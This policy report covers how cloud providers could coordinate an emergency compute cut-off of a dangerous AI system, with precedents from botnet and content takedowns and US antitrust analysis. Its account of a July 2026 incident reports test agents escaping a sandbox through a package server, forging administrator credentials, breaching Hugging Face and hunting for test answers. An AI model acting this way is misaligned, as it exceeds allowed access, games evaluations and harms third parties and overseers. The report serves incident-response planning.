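No GPU cloud belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Its member list does not include CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI, Nscale, Lambda or TensorWave, nor does it include Oracle. According to Just Security, SpaceX's AI business is not a member either, although SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. A warning sent only to the Forum could therefore miss the operators of up to four in ten of the world's AI data centres.

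Membership of the ISACs and of CISA's programme is only partly public, so it is hard to identify a GPU cloud that belongs to no channel at all. A developer planning for an emergency should assume it would have to call each GPU cloud directly and collect the telephone numbers beforehand.

### Who knew what in July 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a developer and a victim holding different parts of the evidence. It began with ExploitGym, an internal test of whether OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. The test agents were supposed to have no internet access. They escaped through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and searched for the test's answers in datasets hosted by Hugging Face.

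Accounts of the attack give different starting dates. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* starts it on 8 July, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* refers to an attack on 11 July. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined events from 7 to 13 July because OpenAI asked them to cover that period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

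According to the log in OpenAI's technical report, the agents first reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems began on 11 July, when the agents first extracted secrets from one of its production machines at 04:38 and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. Agents in a separate OpenAI workload had already misused leaked Hugging Face user credentials in May, but OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two incidents.

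| Date | Event | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | An alert leads staff to the test; they let it continue | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken over its package server | It connects the damage to agents, rebuilds the server and resumes cyber tests | Nothing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | Unaware | Nothing |
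| 11–13 July | Agents take credentials, code and data from Hugging Face | Unaware | It detects and stops an intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | It learns of the attack but not of its own part | The attacker is an AI agent system; the model is unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | It asks whether the attack affected its data | No change |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test | Its agents have misbehaved internally; it sees no link to Hugging Face | No change |
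| 20 July | The companies compare evidence | Its own agents were probably responsible | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly attributes the attack to its models | | |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, but OpenAI's later and more detailed report gives 17 July.

About nine days after the first theft of secrets, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the delay at roughly ten days. By contrast, OpenAI calculates that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

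### Why contact was not enough

The exchange on 17 July shows that the two companies could reach each other. OpenAI asked the wrong question because it was worried about its own data and did not yet suspect its own agents. It was responding to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described how the attacker had worked but did not list network addresses, hostnames or account names that readers could compare with their own records.

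Three days later, on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. From these matches, the companies knew within a day of OpenAI finding the credentials that they were probably looking at one incident.

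If Hugging Face had circulated the hostname and the account on 16 July, OpenAI could plausibly have recognised them four days sooner. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed either, so the warning might have gained less time than that. It would also have come too late to prevent the break-in, which had ended on 13 July. OpenAI had better opportunities internally. It accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and estimates, with hindsight, that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

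### An incident without a cloud cut-off

OpenAI stopped its own tests and Hugging Face closed the holes in its own systems, so this was not a joint cut-off by cloud companies. The available accounts do not describe any cloud provider suspending OpenAI's account or asking a rival to do so.

In the attack, the agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it to relay traffic and run code. Modal says that nobody compromised its platform. Suspending the customer would have removed a useful relay, but the agents would have kept working because their models were running at OpenAI.

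OpenAI's clean-up also shows that even a willing developer in control of its machines can struggle to find every copy. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the main model's family. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another version of a model from that family, which it had missed because that version received little traffic. A cloud company searching its customers' accounts for an unfamiliar model would have had far less information to work with.

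Warnings to other victims took longer still. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used accounts at four other services during the incident, and promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. By 25 September, after a wider review of its models' behaviour, it had notified dozens of third parties. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI later raised the number to more than 100 organisations, counting notices sent through 26 September. TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

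Many of these notices concerned past, fairly minor intrusions that the developers discovered only when they searched old records. They show that a cloud company cannot count on the developer to notice first, but leave open how quickly a company would send an urgent warning about a system that was still running.

### What a warning should contain

The July incident suggests that a new telephone line would achieve little unless companies also agreed on what to send over it. A usable warning would need at least the following fields.

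| Field | What the sender should supply |
|---|---|
| Sender authentication | A digital signature, plus a call-back on a number agreed in advance |
| Indicators | Account identifiers, hostnames, network addresses, stolen credentials and file hashes, with the time the sender saw each one |
| Confidence | Separate estimates that the system is dangerous and that the recipient is hosting it, with the original source of the evidence |
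| Requested action | One specific step, such as searching records, refusing extra capacity or suspending an account, and when to take it |
| Expiry | The time at which the request lapses unless the sender renews it |
| Contact | A person on duty who can answer questions and has authority to withdraw the warning |

Hugging Face could have sent a limited warning on 16 July, assuming it had found the hostname by then. It could have listed the hostname and the outside storage account as indicators, with high confidence that the attacker had used them but no claim about who owned them. It could then have asked recipients to search for both and report any match within a day. Hugging Face would not have had to accuse anyone, and recipients could have answered without revealing much about their customers.

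Authentication needs particular care when the threat is a capable AI system. OpenAI's agents stole the key that its package server used to sign login credentials, then used it to forge administrator credentials that the server accepted. They also obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. A company in that position could not safely coordinate a response on its own chat system, because the attacker might read the plan or join the discussion. The signing key for warnings should therefore be on a device not connected to the machines that run AI models, and the call-back should go through an outside telephone network.

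The indicators have to be specific enough to search for, and some of them will soon be out of date. Hugging Face described an attacker that operated from many short-lived environments and kept moving its command system between public services. A network address from such an attack might belong to somebody else by the next morning. An expiry time limits the harm to that new user and requires the sender to review the evidence again before asking for an extension. File hashes and stolen credentials stay useful for longer. When an indicator identifies a customer, the sender should include only what the recipient needs for the search, because it is giving a competitor information about that customer's business.

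If a warning names the original source of its evidence, the recipient can see when several warnings rely on the same bulletin. The sender can request action but should leave the decision to the recipient, partly because an agreement between rivals to drop a customer raises antitrust questions. Asking the recipient to search its own records mostly avoids those questions.

The recipient also needs tools that can process the warning. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A cloud company that relied on a commercial model to process warnings could run into the same filters. That model might even be the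 target system, which is a good reason to have a second model from another developer ready.

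## What earlier industry coalitions did

Companies that receive a warning can share signals or act jointly. In signal sharing, they pool indicators, and each company decides alone how to respond to a match. In joint action, several parties take the same step against the same target, and the step may achieve little if one of them doesn't take it. A simultaneous compute cut-off would be joint action, but the technology industry's standing coalitions mostly share signals. The best-known joint actions were one-off campaigns against criminal networks. Joint action also carries more legal risk, since an agreement between rivals to act together worries antitrust lawyers more than an exchange of facts.

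### A shared list of terrorist videos

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit through which online platforms help each other deal with terrorist material. It began in 2017 with four members and had 39 by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Google and Microsoft take part, and Anthropic joined in 2025. X, a founding member as Twitter, left that year to concentrate on its own safety work.

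GIFCT's main tool is a database of hashes. When a member finds a terrorist video that fits the agreed categories, it adds the video's hash to the database. Other members compare new uploads with the database and review any matches under their own rules. Adding a hash never removes anything from another member's site. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items, or nearly six per item, because copies that look the same can have different hashes. A search for model weights would have the same problem.

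GIFCT also has a protocol for attacks that the attacker films. Until September 2025 it had four conditions, which GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* lists:

- a real attack
- video by the attacker or an accomplice
- footage of murder or attempted murder
- distribution on members' platforms, or so widely online that this seems inevitable

No single person or company can activate the protocol, and GIFCT's board must approve. In 2025, GIFCT and its members alerted each other to 113 violent incidents. GIFCT activated its response framework for 14 of them and opened the database to the attacker's own footage in only two. The conditions for activation are narrow and mostly factual, so the board has little to argue about in an emergency. Cloud companies would find it much harder to define a dangerous AI system as precisely.

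The best-documented use of the protocol followed an attack in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022. A gunman killed ten people at a supermarket and broadcast the shooting on Twitch, a streaming site. Grayson (2022) reported in *How Twitch took down Buffalo shooter's stream in under 2 minutes* that Twitch stopped the broadcast in under two minutes, when 22 people were watching. The shooting began at 2:30 pm, according to *Agnostic About Extremism*, a study by the ADL, an American anti-hate group. GIFCT activated the protocol 2 hours and 22 minutes later, at 4:52 pm, although it was already exchanging information with members. Over the next 26 hours, approximately, members added about 870 distinct images and videos to the database, GIFCT (2022) reported.

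Copies of the video still spread. It soon had more than three million views, and some links stayed on Facebook for up to nine hours, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*. Grayson reports that Facebook users shared one link to a copy on Streamable, a lesser-known site, 46,000 times. GIFCT acknowledged in *Incident Response* (2022) that the database could hold hashes of images and videos but not yet of web addresses, so members could not use it to recognise links to copies on sites outside the coalition. GIFCT had rehearsed the protocol with its members four days before the attack, so lack of practice was not the problem.

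The ADL called the protocol inadequate. That may be harsh, since nobody knows how far the video would have spread without it. GIFCT's figures don't show how much the protocol limited the spread, because they count the items members added to the database, not the copies members removed.

More recent activations were not obviously faster. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* dates an attack in San Diego to 18 May 2026 and one in Montreal to 22 June. GIFCT activated the protocol at 11:18 the next morning for San Diego (GIFCT, 2026) and at 5:38 the next morning for Montreal (GIFCT, *Incident Response*, 2026). The footage may have surfaced late in both cases, so the process may not have been slow. Still, one company acting alone in Buffalo needed two minutes, while a rehearsed coalition needed more than two hours just to authorise its members to share hashes. Cloud companies would have to settle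 approvals beforehand if they faced a system that could copy itself in less time than that.

### Child-safety signals across different kinds of company

Lantern is a similar programme for finding people who sexually exploit children online. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched it in 2023 after a two-year pilot. By the end of 2025 it had 31 participants, three of them financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Each signs a legal agreement with the others and goes through training and a compliance review every year. As with GIFCT, a signal triggers no automatic action, and the participant receiving it acts only if it finds a breach of its own policies.

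In one case from the report, Meta passed account details to the other participants while investigating a man who produced and shared abuse material. Block, the payments company behind Cash App, used them to find and close 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of such material. Microsoft took action against several Xbox accounts. On its own, Block could see the payments but not the messages that explained them, and a cloud provider with only its billing records is in much the same position.

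Participants shared 983,602 signals in 2025, but most were web addresses and file hashes, and only 6,941 were account details. They reported acting against about 31,500 accounts, down from 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The fall may partly reflect changes in how companies count, because reporting results is voluntary and the coalition calls its figures a minimum. But the coalition also wants members to send more recent signals, since many old ones lead to activity the recipient has already dealt with.

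Speed is another weakness. In 2025, only five participants had connected their own software to the database. Another 22 used it through a web interface, and the remaining four had not finished setting up access. Manual access is tolerable for an investigation lasting weeks, but in an emergency lasting hours, a provider whose staff must log in and read each warning would probably be among the last to act.

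The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) studied the programme's risks to human rights before it started. BSR warned that signals lose context as they pass between companies, and that a mistake does more harm when several companies cut off the same innocent person. It added that legal pressure could push participants to act on every signal automatically, although the programme is voluntary. Cloud companies could face the same pressure after a serious AI incident, because their lawyers would not want to defend a decision to ignore a warning.

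According to BSR, Lantern's participants have also promised not to accept signals directly from governments and must disclose any government request within 14 days. The rule protects users from covert state surveillance. A coalition of cloud companies could hardly adopt it if it wanted a government institute to confirm that alarms are genuine.

### Rival clouds under the same attack

In August 2023 a new kind of attack hit Google, Amazon and Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites. The attack exploited HTTP/2, one of the protocols browsers use to request web pages. The attackers' machines overloaded servers by repeatedly sending requests and immediately cancelling them, as fast as they could. Google measured a peak of 398 million requests per second, more than seven times its previous record. *HTTP/2 Zero-Day vulnerability results in record-breaking DDoS attacks* (Bourzikas,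 2023) reports that about 20,000 hijacked computers were enough to produce record-breaking traffic.

Each of the three companies noticed the attacks independently, according to Dark Reading's *Internet-Wide Zero-Day Bug Fuels Largest-Ever DDoS Event*. Kiner and April (2023), in *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date*, report that Google then coordinated a response with other cloud providers and the makers of web-server software, and shared information about the attacks and defences during the attacks. The three companies jointly disclosed the flaw, which they called Rapid Reset, on 10 October, about six weeks after the attacks began. The US government's alert, CISA's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Vulnerability, CVE-2023-44487* (2023), referred readers to the companies' own explanations.

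The defence seems to have worked. Google reported that its services were largely unaffected, and Cloudflare reported brief errors for a small number of customers. Both companies sell security products, so they had a reason to understate the damage, but a serious outage at either would have been hard to hide.

Rapid Reset is the best evidence that rival clouds can talk to each other during a live emergency. The companies restricted the details for weeks so that software makers could prepare fixes, then published on an agreed day. Bourzikas expected the announcement to start a race between attackers and those who had not yet installed a fix. In a joint cut-off, providers would likewise prepare quietly and then take a step that everyone, including the adversary, would notice.

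However, the companies agreed to something much easier than a cut-off. Each repaired its own systems and protected its own customers, which it would have wanted to do even if the others had refused. They also did not need to debate whether the threat was real, because all three could see it happening.

### Conficker's domain names

Conficker was a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer. It appeared in late 2008 and by some estimates infected 15 million machines at its peak, according to Schwartz (2011), *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that run commands sent by whoever controls it. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic.

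A botnet's weak point is usually the server that issues its orders, because defenders can block the server once they learn its address. Conficker's author avoided a fixed address by having each infected machine generate a list of meaningless domain names every day. The machines all applied the same formula to the date, then tried to contact servers at the resulting names for instructions. The author could run the formula for a future date, register one of the names, and have a server ready there on that day.

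Researchers worked out the formula from copies of the worm, so they could compute the same lists in advance and try to take the names first. The defenders had to take every name on every list, because the author needed only one free name. Early versions generated 250 names a day. A later version, active from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 a day under more than 100 top-level domains, most of them national ones such as .ca for Canada and .ch for Switzerland.

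Each top-level domain has its own registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names under it. The Canadian registry cannot block a Swiss name, and neither can Microsoft or an American court acting alone. The defenders therefore needed registries in many countries to block the next day's names before the infected machines looked them up. A single registry that did nothing could have left the malware's author hundreds of usable names a day.

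The Conficker Working Group organised the work of containing the worm. About two dozen technology and security companies set it up with universities and research institutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. Schwartz puts the group at 15 people, perhaps meaning its core. Containment took far longer than a single coordinated strike. The *Conficker Summary Review* (2010), by the security team at ICANN, which coordinates domain names, covers nearly a year.

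iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group's biggest success was keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet. Its biggest failure was that it could not clean the infected machines. Millions still carried the worm in January 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011), and domain names still had to be blocked. Nobody had identified the author.

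Most of these findings come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Nearly everyone interviewed for it judged the blocking a success. People who worked on a project tend to think well of it, and nobody can know what Conficker's author would have done with the botnet. Still, the botnet did surprisingly little damage for its size, which fits their account.

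The US government contributed little to the effort. One person told the reviewers it had "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", according to Route Fifty (2011), and it mostly received information while sharing little in return. Companies and registries therefore showed they could run a worldwide blocking campaign without a government in charge. But they had months to build it, and they could use the malware author's own formula to list every target.

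### The host that two carriers dropped

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose customers included distributors of child abuse images, fake pharmacies and the controllers of six large botnets. Complaints had achieved little. A *Washington Post* blog studied the company for four months and then took its findings to the two carriers that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, according to eWeek's *Notorious Spam-Linked Web Hosting Service Goes Offline* (2008). Both carriers cut it off on 11 November 2008. An IronPort manager quoted in Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) said the connection went dead at 1:30 pm Pacific time.

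This is the closest precedent here for a joint cut-off, because two competing suppliers dropped the same paying customer at almost the same time. There is no sign that they had an agreement, and no court ordered the cut-off. Both had received the same evidence from a journalist, and each could have reached its decision alone. Cloud companies might avoid some of the legal trouble an agreement would cause if they could achieve the same effect through parallel decisions, but in this case the journalist needed four months to assemble the evidence.

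Spam fell sharply, although estimates differ. IronPort, an email-security company, saw an immediate drop of more than 40%. It later put the drop at two-thirds, while the SpamCop service reported three-quarters, according to Softpedia. A study of email arriving at a British internet provider, summarised in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), confirmed the fall. It also found that the shutdown disproportionately affected some makeshift methods for detecting spam. This suggests that filters would have caught much of the missing spam anyway, so users may have gained less than the totals imply.

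McColo was back online within four days. On Saturday 15 November it bought a connection through a reseller to a third carrier, the European company Telia, which had equipment in San Jose. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, assumed that the reseller had not heard the news. Telia cancelled the connection within a few hours. By then the botnets had started sending spam again, and their operators had used the time to move some of their infrastructure elsewhere, according to Softpedia.

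The Rustock and Srizbi botnets, which had both used McColo's servers, revived in the last days of November, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008). In December one security company estimated that spam had returned to about two-thirds of its earlier level, while IronPort estimated less than half. McColo's brief reconnection was probably not the only cause of the recovery, since the operators could also have rebuilt their servers from copies held elsewhere. Digital Trends' *Spam Levels Rising After McColo Shutdown* still called the shutdown's impact surprisingly long-lasting.

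If the target were an AI system, a few hours with one uninformed provider could do more damage than in the McColo case, because a thief would only have to copy the weights, whereas McColo's customers had to regain control of thousands of infected machines. This is a reason to warn resellers and small providers before the shutdown, as well as the largest companies, although every additional recipient could leak the plan.

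### A takedown under court orders

GameOver Zeus was a botnet that stole banking passwords. Its infected machines passed orders to one another, so cutting off a single host like McColo would not have stopped it. They could also fall back on a list of generated domain names, as Conficker's could. In June 2014 the US Department of Justice announced that it had taken control of the network's communications with help from foreign police forces and private security companies. Orders from a federal court in Pittsburgh allowed the authorities to redirect the infected machines to a substitute server.

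The orders gave the companies legal cover and allowed the government to compel American registries to cooperate. The court kept the case sealed until the operation had begun, so the participants could prepare in secret. By July, nearly all the active machines were contacting only the government's server, and the number of infected machines had fallen by 31%. But most owners had not removed the malware, and criminals soon released a new version. The botnet had been active since 2011, and the authorities needed a long time to prepare. Cloud companies could not wait that long for a court if an AI system were already spreading.

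### How far the comparison holds

The cases differ most in who had the authority to act and how long it took.

| Case | Who acted | What prompted it | Legal basis | From warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT, Buffalo 2022 | Platforms, each alone | The attacker's video | Platforms' own terms and a sharing agreement | 2 hours 22 minutes from attack to activation |
| Lantern | Companies, each alone | Abuse that a participant found | Own policies and a legal agreement | No common deadline |
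| Rapid Reset | Google, Amazon, Cloudflare and software makers | Attacks on their own networks | Control of their own systems | Immediate defence; six weeks to disclosure |
| Conficker | Companies, researchers and registries | Spread of the worm | Mostly voluntary cooperation | Months |
| McColo | Two carriers | A journalist's evidence | Each carrier's own decision | Four months of investigation before the carriers were told |
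| GameOver Zeus | US authorities, foreign police and companies | A criminal investigation | US court orders | Almost three years after the botnet appeared |

The most obvious difference from cutting off a major AI developer is how much the company gives up. A platform that blocks a hash loses one video, a registry that blocks a randomly generated domain name loses almost nothing, and the two carriers that dropped McColo lost only one hosting company. Anthropic's contract with AWS averages nearly $30 million a day. None of the earlier cases shows that a business will give up one of its largest customers on a rival's warning.

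The effect on bystanders matters even more. The Conficker group did not have to consider who would suffer if the botnet's author lost control, because a botnet has no lawful users, but a commercial model may have millions. With Lantern, the risk is that several companies cut off one innocent person, whereas a coordinated compute termination would cut off everyone who relies on the developer.

Both objections are much weaker for a stolen copy in a thief's own account, which resembles a botnet's command server, but that account would be hard to find. Conficker's defenders could calculate the next day's targets from a formula, and McColo's carriers knew which connection to close. Cloud companies would have no list of accounts to shut down, so they would have to share signals to build one before they could act together.

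Cloud companies have one advantage over the people who fought botnets, because they own the machines on which an AI system runs and can stop them completely. The computers in a botnet belonged to millions of strangers, and defenders could only block the commands sent to them. The malware stayed in place, so Conficker's domain names had to be blocked for years. Cloud companies also need to stop the machines completely, because an AI agent may keep working towards its goal without further commands, whereas a bot mostly waits for them.

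The coalitions also had an easier time agreeing on what was wrong. Almost every company and government opposes child abuse, spam and bank fraud, and GIFCT's members limited their database to severe material that most of them agree on. But if an AI developer disputes the danger, respectable experts may agree with it. Google and Amazon cooperated readily against Rapid Reset because the attackers threatened both of them and neither stood to gain from the other's losses. A warning about Claude or GPT could divide them because they have different commercial ties to the developers.

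## Antitrust law on an agreed cut-off

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to stop serving one customer, they would form a group boycott, an agreement among firms not to deal with a particular party. US courts have condemned some group boycotts without weighing the reasons for them. The legal risk of a cut-off depends mostly on whether the providers agreed to it or each decided alone, and on whether the target competes with any of them. A thief running stolen model weights is unlikely to sue, but a rival developer that disputed the danger could have a strong case. No court appears to have ruled on a joint cut-off of an AI system, so lawyers would have to reason from boycott cases in other industries, such as those involving dresses, televisions and stationery.

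### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Every commercial contract restrains trade a little, since a firm that promises its goods to one buyer cannot sell them to another. Courts therefore strike down only the restraints they find unreasonable.

A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls this the key element of a section 1 case. A provider that drops a customer on its own has not made an agreement, even if its competitors independently do the same on the same day.

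If there was an agreement, the court chooses between two tests. Under the per se rule, it condemns the agreement without weighing its benefits. Courts reserve this rule for practices that almost always harm competition, such as fixing prices or dividing markets. Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Proving that the AI system was dangerous could help the providers only under the rule of reason, and even then the defense might fail, because public safety is not obviously a benefit to competition.

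The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring cases. A private plaintiff that wins receives three times its loss, known as treble damages. If an illegal cut-off cost a developer $200 million in profits, the award would be $600 million. Each participant is liable for the whole sum, so a small GPU cloud could go bankrupt over a cut-off led by the hyperscalers.

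### The boycott cases

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a group of dressmakers in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), even though their boycott had a good cause. The Guild's 176 manufacturers, who sold more than 60% of the more expensive women's garments in the United States, refused to supply shops that sold cheap copies of their designs. Neither patents nor copyright protected those designs. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and circulated the names of uncooperative retailers on red cards.

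The Guild argued that the boycott was reasonable and protected workers and consumers, but the FTC declined to hear much of its evidence. The Court agreed with the FTC and added that even if every state had outlawed copying, the manufacturers could not have combined to police it themselves. It also called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and tribunals.

A pact between cloud companies could closely resemble the Guild. It would need someone to examine the evidence, a panel to decide whether a system was dangerous, and perhaps a list of providers that refused to take part. Punishing those providers would strengthen the resemblance. But the Guild aimed to destroy a cheaper form of competition, while a cloud company without its own AI model has little to gain from stopping someone else's.

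The target's small size does not matter either. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a San Francisco appliance shop alleged that Broadway-Hale, a chain with a branch next door, had conspired with ten national manufacturers and their distributors to refuse it supplies or sell to it only on bad terms. The defendants replied that hundreds of other shops sold competing appliances, so the public had lost nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence and sent the case to trial. A joint cut-off of a start-up's model would therefore not become lawful merely because customers had plenty of other models to choose from. The Court distinguished the case from a single trader's refusal to deal with another.

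The providers' best precedent is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one member without an explanation or a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule automatically. It explained that the boycotts it had condemned in earlier cases usually shared several features, though a boycott could be illegal without having all of them. The table applies those features to two possible targets.

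| Feature of boycotts the Court had condemned | A commercial model whose developer disputes the danger | A stolen copy in a thief's account |
|---|---|---|
| The boycotters compete with the target | Yes for hyperscalers with their own models; usually no for GPU clouds | Not in any lawful business |
| They cut off something it needs to compete | Yes, computing power | Yes, but it has no lawful business to lose |
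| They dominate the market | Probably, if the three hyperscalers act together | Probably |
| They have no plausible argument that the boycott improves the market | Disputed, since safety may not count | They can argue that customers benefit when providers keep thieves off their machines |

A pact to cut off a commercial model could have most of these features, so a court might well apply the per se rule. The case against a pact to cut off a thief running a stolen model is much weaker. The plaintiff would more likely be an unwitting business whose account contained the stolen copy.

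The Court also held in *Northwest* that a hearing does not make a per se illegal boycott lawful, and that the lack of one does not make a lawful expulsion illegal. Providers could still have good reasons to offer an appeal, but it would not protect them from antitrust law.

When another law lets an industry police itself, antitrust liability can depend on the procedure the industry follows. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), which the *Northwest* opinion summarises, the exchange ordered its members to remove their direct telephone lines to a non-member broker. It gave him no notice or reasons. Securities law allowed the exchange to regulate its members' dealings, but the Court held that this did not protect it from antitrust liability when it had refused the broker's request for an explanation and a hearing. If Congress created a body to order cut-offs but did not mention antitrust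 law, courts might similarly expect it to treat the target fairly. Advance notice would defeat the purpose of a surprise cut-off. *Silver* does not settle whether a prompt hearing afterwards would be enough, but it might be, since the Court objected to the exchange ignoring the broker's request.

### Whether danger is a defence

The U.S. Supreme Court has twice refused to let firms justify a restraint by pointing to the public good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to submit competitive bids, arguing that price competition would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Congress had already decided that competition produces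 better results, so the engineers could not argue that their industry was too dangerous for competition.

The second case involved about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented defendants too poor to pay. In September 1983 most of them stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. Within ten days, officials feared that the criminal courts would collapse, and the city agreed to pay $35 an hour. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the old fees had been unreasonably low and that the increase had improved legal representation. It still held the boycott illegal and said that judging the "social utility" of price-fixing was not its task.

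Cloud providers could distinguish both cases. The engineers claimed that competition itself was dangerous. The providers would claim only that one system was dangerous, and cutting it off would leave competition between all the others intact. The lawyers boycotted the city to raise their own pay, but a provider that drops a large customer loses money. Both arguments are reasonable, though a hyperscaler with a competing model would find the second one hard to make because its model might pick up the target's customers.

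The distinction may not be enough even under the rule of reason, where public-safety justifications do not fare well either, according to Just Security. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that *Professional Engineers* may prevent courts from offsetting harm to competition with benefits unrelated to competition. Felstead is slightly more hopeful and suggests that courts might be more lenient about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the transaction.

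### When separate decisions look like an agreement

The safest legal course is for each provider to decide alone, and Amazon has already defended one such decision in court. AWS suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, saying Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores at about the same time. Parler sued, alleging that AWS had conspired with Twitter, another AWS customer, to eliminate a competitor. A federal judge in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore the service. The judge found very little evidence of an agreement, even though several large companies had acted against Parler within days of each other. The ruling was only preliminary, and Parler dropped the federal case that March.

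A joint cut-off would give a plaintiff more evidence of an agreement than similar conduct alone. Courts accept that competitors can act alike for independent reasons, so they look for further evidence, such as private meetings or conduct that makes no sense for a firm acting alone. A judge might doubt that AWS would give up a customer as large as Anthropic without knowing that Google and Microsoft were about to do the same. AWS's best defense would be evidence that it had concluded the system was dangerous before it learned what the others planned.

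A warning can become evidence of an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding that they restrict how cheaper cinemas showed their films. The letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received it. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court accepted this as enough to infer an agreement.

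A warning that lists every cloud provider and asks them all to cut off compute at 2 pm would look uncomfortably similar. The sender would be safer sending the evidence, leaving the decision and timing to each recipient, and keeping each recipient's answer confidential from the others. The sender could still tell everyone when it intends to publish the warning. Each provider would then have its own reason to act shortly before publication, because the target system could read the published warning. The cuts would happen closer together without any provider promising to act, though the timing would be less precise than with an agreed time.

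### One emergency, four arrangements

Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a commercial AI model has taken over some of its developer's administrative accounts, and the developer denies it. Three hyperscalers and two GPU clouds run the model, and some of the hyperscalers sell competing models. The table ranks four possible responses from lowest to highest antitrust risk.

| Arrangement | Risk | Best argument for the providers | Best argument for the developer |
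|---|---|---|---|
| They share only indicators | Low | They exchange technical facts and promise nothing | The facts reveal details of a competitor's business |
| Each decides alone after a common warning | Low to moderate | There is no agreement, and each has its own evidence | They all acted at once, at a cost none would have accepted alone |
| An outside body triggers the cut | Moderate to high | An independent expert chose the target, using criteria fixed in advance | Each provider promised to obey because the others did |
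| All sign a pact to cut | High | The pact covers only emergencies, and the signatories lose money | Competitors agreed to deny a rival the computing power it needs |

Felstead reaches a similar ranking for a different problem, in which AI developers agree to pause their own work after a model fails a safety test. A truly voluntary pause raises little concern, while a signed agreement risks being treated as a per se illegal limit on output. If each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, the risk is somewhere in between, because the auditor is independent but one company's failed test still forces its competitors to stop.

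The antitrust risk depends heavily on the outside body's powers. If the body only publishes findings that each provider is free to ignore, the arrangement is close to a common warning. If every provider has signed a contract to obey it, the risk is close to that of a pact, and the Guild's tribunals are a relevant precedent. A government order would mostly remove the antitrust problem, because a firm that obeys a binding legal command is not conspiring with its competitors.

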